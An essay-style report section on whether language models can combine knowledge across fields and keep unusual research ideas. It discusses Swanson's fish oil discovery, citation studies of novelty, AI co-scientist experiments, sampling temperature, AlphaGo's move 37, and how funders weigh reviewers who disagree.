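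Repeated feedback can make up for mediocre judgment. A model that chooses poorly at first on TasteVal has many more chances, while a funder may get only one or two before the money runs out. A win on the short task is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on the long one, where the experts' relative strengths could also be different.

A funder could use old records to test a model against long-term results without a long wait. It could train the model on its panels' scores from 20 years ago, then compare the model's and the panels' scores with what the projects eventually produced. The underlying language model would have to be trained only on text from before those panels met, since a current model's training data may show which projects succeeded. The funder would also need a way to track what happened to the proposals it rejected.

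## Combining knowledge from different fields

In Cunningham's formal model, a computer that learns from two people can answer a question that neither could answer alone. Similarly, a real model learns from specialists who never read each other's papers, so it might identify a reason a research proposal will fail or succeed that no single reviewer could see.

A model can draw on separate specialists in two ways. It can rely on the specialist who knows the answer, which works when specialists write mostly about their own subjects, as Theorem 2.1 requires. It can also combine facts from different specialists. Suppose a cryptographer writes that a product uses strong encryption, a lawyer writes that a certain country bans imports of strong encryption, and nobody writes that importing the product there is illegal. The model then has to produce an answer that appears nowhere in its training data.

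### The two-step fact experiment

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could combine different experts' knowledge in their fictional world of people, places and things. Each simulated expert knew one cluster of related facts and wrote nothing false. Each test question required two facts from different clusters. For example, to name the award a film's screenwriter had received, the model had to combine one expert's knowledge of who wrote the film with another's knowledge of which award that writer had won.

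The researchers trained a language model with a billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 sentences, each joining two facts from the same expert's cluster, to teach the model what two-fact questions look like.

| Method | Accuracy on questions that span two experts |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Answering directly | 34% |
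| Answering directly, after training on more varied wording | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so it had the knowledge it needed and mostly failed to join it.

Writing out the screenwriter's name helps because the model then only has to answer "Which award did this person receive?", which an expert has already answered. Without the written name, the model has to identify the screenwriter and look up the award in one internal pass, even though no training example connected this film with this award.

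Abreu and colleagues also explain why a model might learn to combine facts. It can memorize each combined answer separately, or it can store the single facts and learn one procedure for chaining them. If training favors simple solutions, the model should learn the procedure once the examples that combine facts clearly outnumber the single facts. The fictional world had about 54,500 single facts, so 80,000 examples should have been enough unless chaining is very hard to learn. The model still got most questions wrong. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added examples, but a specialist can supply only as many examples as their own field contains.

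Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, so the last row of the table is the better guide to what they can do. But the questions also made the task easier by specifying exactly which two facts to connect, which research problems rarely do.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a connection nobody had asked about between two sets of medical papers. One set linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold, to thick, slow-flowing blood. The other showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. Together they implied that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which, according to Swanson, nobody had proposed.

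*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's. The two groups were connected logically but not by citations, so a reader following the references in one would not have found the other.

Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah then reported a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of fish oil or olive oil. In the full account, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before cold triggered an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the form without an underlying disease. The researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

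Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, counted this result as support for his method. The support is encouraging but modest, because a split at least as favorable as 5 of 11 against 1 of 9 would occur about 12% of the time even if fish oil did nothing. The trial's stated rationale, that fish oil helps blood vessels cope with a poor blood supply, also differs somewhat from Swanson's, which relied on blood thickness. His conclusion may be right even if blood thickness is not the main reason.

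Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, reproduced the discovery with computer searches, but by then they knew what they were looking for. Each half of the argument is easy to look up once someone suggests blood thickness as the middle link, but it is hard to pick that link from all the others. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter with the same title as Swanson's, proposed searching for longer chains and accepted that this would multiply the possible hypotheses. If every concept connects to 100 others, there are 10,000 chains with one middle link and a million with two from a given starting concept, and someone still has to decide which of them deserve a trial.

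### Unusual combinations and outsiders

Citation records give a rough idea of how often unusual combinations succeed. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) studied 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often scientists cited the two together to how often this would happen by chance. They then classified each paper by how common its typical pair and its more unusual pairs were. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years.

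| | Includes unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair is highly conventional | 9.11% are hits | 5.82% are hits |
| Typical pair is less conventional | 5.33% are hits | 2.05% are hits |

The most successful papers had a very conventional base with a few unusual additions, a mix found in only about 7% of papers. Papers that were novel throughout succeeded only slightly more often than the average of 5%. Swanson's argument was similar to the most successful papers, since each half was ordinary medicine and only the connection between them was new.

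In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) trained a model to predict which keywords and which cited journals would appear together in future papers. They called a paper surprising when the model gave its combination a low probability. Among biomedical papers, those with the most surprising combinations of both keywords and journals were about five times as likely as a random paper to be in the most cited 10%.

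They then compared scientists with varied careers, teams with varied members, and "expeditions", in which scientists publish for an audience far from their own field. Expeditions were the best predictor. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits.

Shi and Evans could study only published papers, so their result doesn't show that an outsider's idea is 3.5 times as likely to be good. Suppose insiders and outsiders each submit 100 papers, including 5 future hits. Reviewers accept all the hits but are much harder on outsiders overall, accepting 35 papers from insiders and 10 from outsiders. The hit rate among published papers is then 14% for insiders and 50% for outsiders, a ratio of 3.5, even though the two groups' submissions were equally good. Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on how skeptical peer reviewers are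 of novel work.

Other evidence on crossing fields is mixed. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* reports a benefit but also cites a study finding that interdisciplinary physics programs in the Netherlands had less impact than programs at the core of physics. Xu, Zheng and colleagues, in *Unlocking the Secrets of Interdisciplinary Research*, found that the benefit depends on the discipline. University of Chicago Magazine's *Blinded by the cite* describes another model involving Evans, in which discoveries that crossed disciplines strongly influenced later writing but received fewer citations. If that is right, a judge trained on citations would undervalue such discoveries.

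### Predicting discoveries from who knows what

Connections between fields depend on people who know both fields, so the distribution of expertise should help predict which connections scientists will make. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) tested this with a network of papers, authors, materials and properties. A program takes random walks through the network, for example from a disease to a paper about it, then to one of the paper's authors, and on to a drug that author once studied. Researchers working on the disease are likely to think of the drugs that the walks reach often.

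For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the program's suggested treatments entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for a model that used only the text of papers. The program also predicted which scientists would make discoveries. Of the 50 it ranked most likely to find new thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% did so within a year.

These are good predictions of what scientists will try. A suggested COVID-19 drug counted as correct once a trial of it began, whether or not it worked.

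Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for ideas that scientists would miss. The program favored materials that seemed relevant from the text of papers but were far in the network from researchers who studied the property. Scientists rarely studied these combinations later, or took longer to reach them. The suggestions still had higher average scores than published discoveries in the cases examined when the preference for distance was moderate.

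Those scores came from physical theory and databases of protein interactions, and nobody tested the suggestions experimentally. Even so, the result points to a risk of imitation. A model trained to predict which ideas scientists will pursue learns to prefer ideas close to what many scientists already study, and would rank these suggestions low.

### Proposals that reached the laboratory

Several groups have recently used language models to propose connections and then tested them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of crossing fields. It describes a Google system that generates hypotheses, compares them in a tournament and revises them. For liver scarring, the system proposed targeting three kinds of gene regulator and named drugs that act on them. Two of the drug treatments reduced scarring in lab-grown liver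 tissue without poisoning the cells. One drug, vorinostat, was already sold to treat cancer.

The same system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia. Oncologists chose five from its top 30, and three of those inhibited leukemia cells. Some of the drugs already had supporting evidence, so the researchers then asked for drugs with none. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, was active against leukemia cells. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukemia cells as against the non-leukemia cells used for comparison. But two of the other three leukemia lines were less sensitive to it than the comparison cells were, which would be a serious problem in a treatment. Researchers had already studied KIRA6's target in this leukemia, so connecting the drug to the disease was a small step.

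*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025) had GPT-4 propose pairs of non-cancer drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells. Three of the first 12 pairs scored above the positive controls. After GPT-4 was given those results, three of its next four pairs showed some synergy, which is an easier standard than scoring above the controls. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and Chang (2025) report that their system proposed ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use, for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. They say nobody had suggested this use before, and their laboratory results supported it.

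*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2026) describes a system that combines research ideas from outside sources and keeps the versions that score best. It produced 40 methods for analyzing single-cell data that beat the top human-made methods on a public leaderboard.

Language models can therefore make cross-field proposals that pass a first experiment. It is less clear how well they judge such proposals. Experts narrowed the list before most of the Co-Scientist experiments, and the software project selected proposals by numerical score. A success rate such as three in five also means little unless we know how many drugs would have passed if the same oncologists had picked from a random list. Like the models tested against research outcomes, these systems learned from more than experts' verdicts.

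### From joined facts to research judgment

Sometimes combining facts from different fields is enough to judge a proposal. For example, a plan might use a new chemical sensor to track a molecule in exercising muscle. A chemist knows that the sensor fails in acid, and a physiologist knows that hard exercise makes muscle acidic. The chemist assumes ordinary conditions, the physiologist assumes that the sensor works, and both score the plan 8. A model that has read both literatures could work out that the experiment will fail.

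Training that model on the reviewers' scores would push it in the wrong direction, toward an 8. The useful knowledge is in the chemist's and physiologist's papers, not in their verdicts. Written reviews should be better training material than scores because they at least contain examples of reviewers chaining facts within their own fields, much like the 80,000 sentences in Abreu and colleagues' experiment.

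Standards are harder to combine than facts. Facts can be combined when the answer to one question is the subject of the next. But if biologists give a project 8 for importance and statisticians give it 4 for rigor, those scores don't determine an overall rating. Averaging them to 6 weighs importance and rigor equally, and knowing more biology or statistics doesn't show whether that is right. Models trained on management journals did poorly in neighboring social sciences, as one would expect if much of what they had learned was specific to management.

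Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers in medicine combined unusual topics but drew on a less unusual mix of journals than the average paper. They attribute this to disciplines overvaluing advances within their own fields. A model trained on which papers won prizes would learn the same preference.

A model trained on expert judgments would also have few ratings of projects that span two fields. Funders usually choose reviewers close to a proposal's topic, so such a project gets a few scores, each from someone who understands one side. Records of past research have a similar gap. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* acknowledges that a system built on pairs of established concepts favors topics that papers already mention often and may miss emerging ones.

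A direct test would take proposals that span two fields and have known outcomes, and compare a model's ranking of them with rankings by specialists in each field. It should include a panel where both kinds of specialist can confer, because a short conversation between the chemist and the physiologist would also have exposed the problem with the sensor.

### Errors of one field and errors of all fields

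Knowledge from other fields can correct a mistake that is confined to one field. In the earlier example of correlated errors, averaging a very large panel still left 0.30 of one expert's error variance. Suppose that 0.20 of this is specific to the field and 0.10 is common to all scientists. If large panels from four fields were equally competent and their field-specific errors were unrelated, averaging them would leave 0.10 + 0.20/4, or 0.15. Adding more fields could not reduce this below 0.10.

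Outsiders are seldom equally competent, so a model would have to use their knowledge more selectively, and its usual way of finding the right specialist can fail. Suppose a field routinely misuses a statistical test. Statisticians have explained the mistake, but in their own journals and without mentioning that field. Nearly everything written about the field's questions comes from its members, so a model that looks for the relevant specialists finds the people who make the mistake. To correct it, the model must connect the statisticians' general rule to the field's practice, the step on which Abreu and colleagues' model performed worst.

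Combining fields doesn't correct an error that every field makes. Gottweis and colleagues note that their system has little access to negative results and may pass on findings that don't replicate. Reading more journals doesn't recover the missing negative results if those journals leave them out too. Conclusions that chain several findings together are even less reliable. If 70% of published findings are true and errors are independent, a chain of two holds 49% of the time and a chain of three holds 34%.

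## Unusual ideas lost when the most typical answer is chosen

Hardly any expert would have named fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome before Swanson connected the two in 1986. A model that imitated those experts and always gave their most common answer would never have suggested it. Low-temperature sampling, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a way to remove errors, favors answers based only on how often experts give them, so it also removes rare insights.

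Suppose that 70% of experts recommend a standard experiment and 1% recommend a brilliant one. The other 29% are split evenly among 29 bad experiments. The usual temperature formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Standard experiment | Brilliant experiment | All 29 bad experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 70% | 1% | 29% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 2.6% | 75.6% |

A low temperature nearly eliminates all 30 rare answers, and raising it makes them all more likely. The 29 bad experiments together remain 29 times as likely as the brilliant one at every temperature. Picking out the brilliant experiment requires information beyond how often the experts gave each answer.

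### The average idea and the best of many

In chess, one blunder can lose the game, so a player gains a lot by avoiding rare mistakes. But a researcher can often drop ideas that fail and keep the one that works, so the best idea may matter more than the average one.

Suppose the values of ideas from one source follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A second source produces more typical ideas, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the expected value of the best idea from each source.

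| Number of ideas | Varied source | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.55 |

The typical source is better for anyone who needs only one or two ideas. With three or more, the best idea from the varied source is better than the best from the typical source, and the gap grows as the number of ideas increases.

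This matters only if someone can recognize the best idea. A random pick from the 100 is worth 0 on average from the varied source and 0.3 from the typical one. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values of the varied ideas, the judge's favorite is worth about 0.75 on average. With the same amount of error, the judge's favorite from the typical source is worth about 0.50. The varied source loses its advantage once the correlation falls to about 0.16. In the earlier example of noisy reviews, a single reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with true worth, and reviewers are worse at ranking proposals that are all strong, so a weak judge could fail to benefit from variety.

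Failed ideas also take up researchers' time. The projects in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* took an average of 103 hours each, so few laboratories could try 100 of them. In medicine, a bad idea can also harm patients before anyone drops it.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a rare but excellent answer comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, DeepMind had first trained the program's neural networks on 30 million moves from human experts' games, until they could predict the human move 57% of the time.

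In the second game, AlphaGo played its now-famous move 37. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

A pure imitator would almost never have played move 37. If the most popular move in that position had a probability of 50%, move 37 was 5,000 times less likely than that move. At a temperature of 0.5, it would have been 25 million times less likely.

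AlphaGo could find the move because the network trained to predict human players' moves only guided which moves the search examined first. As the search continued, the choice depended increasingly on how well each line of play seemed to turn out. Part of that estimate came from a second network, which had learned from self-play games to predict the winner from any position.

AlphaGo's developers had one network that imitated human moves and a stronger one that they had improved through self-play. The imitating network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. That variety was useful for suggesting moves once another part of the system could evaluate them.

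Lee won the fourth game with the help of move 78, which also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Human players therefore have rare insights too, but a model that always chooses the most common move discards them even when they are in its training data.

Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks its coding agent AlphaEvolve had a "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. A computer can check such a method, just as it can check who won a game of Go. He adds that truly original invention would require more, such as inventing a game as deep as Go. There is no comparable check for whether a new game is that deep, or for most research proposals.

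### How much variety models lose

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an early study of idea generation, had a language model write 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Only about 200 were left after the researchers removed any idea too similar to an earlier one. By the arithmetic above, the best of 4,000 unrelated ideas would be worth about 3.6, and the best of 200 about 2.7.

Some of that repetition came from the method rather than the model. In *Nova* (2024), a model planned literature searches to make its current set of ideas more novel and varied, which produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as the same approach without planned searches.

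Using several models instead of one adds only limited variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. On its similarity scale, unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

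These scores exaggerate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) note that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They compared only responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

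Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river, but that is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human responses for comparison but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared human and model research ideas in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new study. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often started from other kinds of gap, such as a missing explanation or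 a risk of failure.

Two features of the study's design probably widen that difference. The prompt told models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages proposals to connect them. The study also compared each model with thousands of authors, and a single author might be just as repetitive as a single model. That comparison is still relevant to a laboratory that replaces many researchers with copies of one model.

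### Hotter sampling and different prompts

Jiang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of raising the temperature. They set it to 2 and used min-p sampling, which excludes any next word much less probable than the most probable one. The most extreme repetition became less common, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. This is a poor test of high temperatures, because min-p excludes many of the rare words that a high temperature makes more likely. Without a rule like min-p, high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

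Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt instead. In one version, they told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. In another, they told it to be a poet known for startling images. The poet prompt nearly tripled one measure of how many ways the responses differed. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

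Neither study had anyone judge whether the more varied responses were good, so it is still unknown whether a higher temperature restores useful novelty or mostly adds errors. In the example with 30 rare experiments, a higher temperature restores useful novelty and adds errors in a fixed proportion.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

The benchmark *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, late 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and *IdeaTaste* compared them with papers that people in those areas published in 2026.

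A language model checked whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan, with more credit for the rarer kinds of match. The 2026 papers don't often match each other either, so Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals' score with the score those papers get against each other. The proposals scored only 18% as high. In a breakdown for two of the models, the proposals matched at most 12% of an area's papers on the problem and at most about 3% on the approach. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped.

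Greater variety also did little to make a model's ideas match human ones. In the field of machine-learning systems, the model K2 Horizon scored 49% for variety of ideas when it could choose its own topics and 83% when it was assigned topics, almost as high as the human papers' 85%. Its score for matching human ideas rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%, compared with 13.6% for the human papers.

An original proposal would also match no paper, so a low score could mean either poor judgment or unusual insight. To find out, 11 reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. The table gives their average ratings for expected success, on a scale from 0 to 100.

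| | Idea has a counterpart on the other side | Idea has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 69 | 72 |
| AI proposals | 54 | 47 |

This supports the most common reply to worries about lost variety, which is that most unusual ideas are bad. If so, an imitator loses little by avoiding them. The earlier citation studies partly support this reply too, since papers that were novel throughout did only slightly better than average.

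The table can't show that people's unusual ideas are better than models'. Authors had already chosen to pursue and publish the human ideas, and had presumably dropped many others. The ratings are also predictions, and the reviewers often guessed the source, labeling the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews and the papers in 39%. Each cell covers just 48 documents, and the six models did not include the strongest available.

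Even if rare ideas are bad on average, a few can be excellent. In the example at the start of this section, 29 of the 30 rare experiments were bad. Whether it is worth searching for the thirtieth depends on how valuable it is and how easily someone can rule out the others.

A second reply is that reasoning models explore more widely. A model that thinks in writing can list 20 ideas, compare them and propose one that wasn't its first. The temperature then affects the choice of idea only indirectly, through the choice of each word, so even a low temperature won't necessarily lead to the most popular idea.

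That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Chen and colleagues found that when the small model Qwen3-8B reasoned first, the share of its ideas that merely combined earlier work fell from 20.6% to 11.0%. This is an improvement in quality, but not necessarily in variety, because a model can still write many good ideas of the same kind. Zhong and colleagues' agents had 20 steps to plan, search the literature and revise, but they still repeated one another heavily when they chose their own topics.

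### Funding by average, disagreement or a single champion

Funders face the same choice between typical and unusual ideas. Most rank proposals by their average score, so a proposal that everyone likes moderately can beat one that two reviewers love and two reject. Some researchers argue that such disagreement indicates a risky idea with large potential benefits.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) tested this on 227 biomedical grants. Disagreement among reviewers did not predict citations, and projects that had divided the reviewers didn't have more extreme successes or failures either. Projects with better average scores did later receive more citations, and those with the very best scores received about twice the normal number for their field and year.

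But the study could hardly have detected the benefit of having one strong supporter among doubtful reviewers. Only 11% of applicants had won funding, and a proposal with such divided reviews would rarely have been funded. In this sample, disagreement usually meant that one reviewer disliked a project the others supported.

The average score also predicts major successes to some extent. *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents Li and Agha's study of NIH grants, in which scores one standard deviation worse were associated with 19% fewer high-impact publications. This study, too, covers only funded projects.

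Better evidence would come from a funder that deliberately supports divisive proposals. Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E, a US agency for energy technology whose program directors can overrule reviewers' scores. The directors tended to choose proposals that experts disagreed about and that reviewers called creative. These choices caused no significant loss in short-term performance. It would take longer to find out whether they led to more breakthroughs.

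Many scientists would accept a similar trade. In *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), biomedical researchers ranked proposals after seeing made-up review scores for each. On a nine-point scale, they gave up 0.1 points of average score for each additional point of variance. With 9 as the best score, they would slightly prefer a proposal with scores of 9, 8, 8, 5 and 4 to one with five 7s, even though its average is 6.8.

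Carson and colleagues estimate that following these preferences would change 5% to 10% of funding decisions when money is tight. Researchers closest to a proposal's subject were the most tolerant of disagreement. The experiment shows what scientists want funders to do, but didn't track research results.

Other funders let each reviewer bypass the average score. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes "golden tickets", which let a reviewer choose one proposal per funding round without anyone else's agreement. The Villum Foundation uses a version of this system, described in its *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025). Three members of a 21-person panel rate each application, every member can cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund all the applications that receive one.

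A golden ticket helps if an enthusiastic reviewer has noticed something that the others missed. If high scores are mostly luck, the ticket funds lucky proposals. Limiting each reviewer to one ticket makes them save it for a proposal they strongly believe in, which should reduce the number of proposals funded by luck.

The same rules could apply to an imitation model, but only if its developer preserves the reviewers' disagreement. A model that predicts the average score rates a proposal scored 7, 7 and 7 about the same as one scored 9, 9 and 3. If the model instead predicts how likely each score is, it could flag proposals that a few reviewers would probably love.

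### A varied generator and a consistent judge

Consistency helps a model judge ideas, but variety is lost mainly when the model generates them, so it seems sensible to separate the two tasks. One model could propose ideas at a high temperature while another scores them consistently. AlphaGo worked roughly like this, with one network trained on human games to suggest moves and another trained on game results to evaluate positions.

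The pairing fails if the judge has learned to penalize unusual ideas. Suppose an idea's value and unusualness are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a perfectly consistent judge scores every idea as its value minus its unusualness. The judge's favorite out of 100 ideas would have an average value of 1.77, compared with 2.51 for an unbiased judge's favorite.

A generator that produces more varied proposals makes this worse. If the spread of unusualness doubles while the spread of value stays the same, the proposal the judge scores highest has a value of only 1.12, because unusualness now accounts for more of the differences in score. The laboratory would keep choosing conventional proposals from a wider range.

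A model could easily learn such a penalty from peer review records. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, had reviewers score mock evaluations of proposals and found that a proposal's risks influenced the scores more than its strengths did. Novel proposals also received lower scores in Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition, though that estimate was fragile. The AI safety researchers in TASTE tended to favor novelty, so a developer would need to measure the penalty in each set of ratings instead of assuming it.

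AI judges may also be least reliable on divisive ideas. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models and other AI judges matched the average rating less well on responses that people disagreed about. Part of that decline is unavoidable, because an average of widely scattered ratings is less precise.

A partial remedy is to compare ideas only with others that are about equally unusual. In the example, a developer could sort the 100 ideas into ten groups by unusualness and take the judge's favorite from each. The penalty for unusualness is nearly the same for every idea within a group, so the most valuable idea would almost always be among the ten chosen. The developer could then run small pilot experiments to look for it.

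The remedy requires a reasonable measure of how unusual an idea is and a judge that scores good unusual ideas above bad ones. If the raters dismissed all unusual ideas alike, a model can't learn that difference from their scores. In that case, the developer would have to run some of the experiments that the judge ranks low and train the judge on the results.
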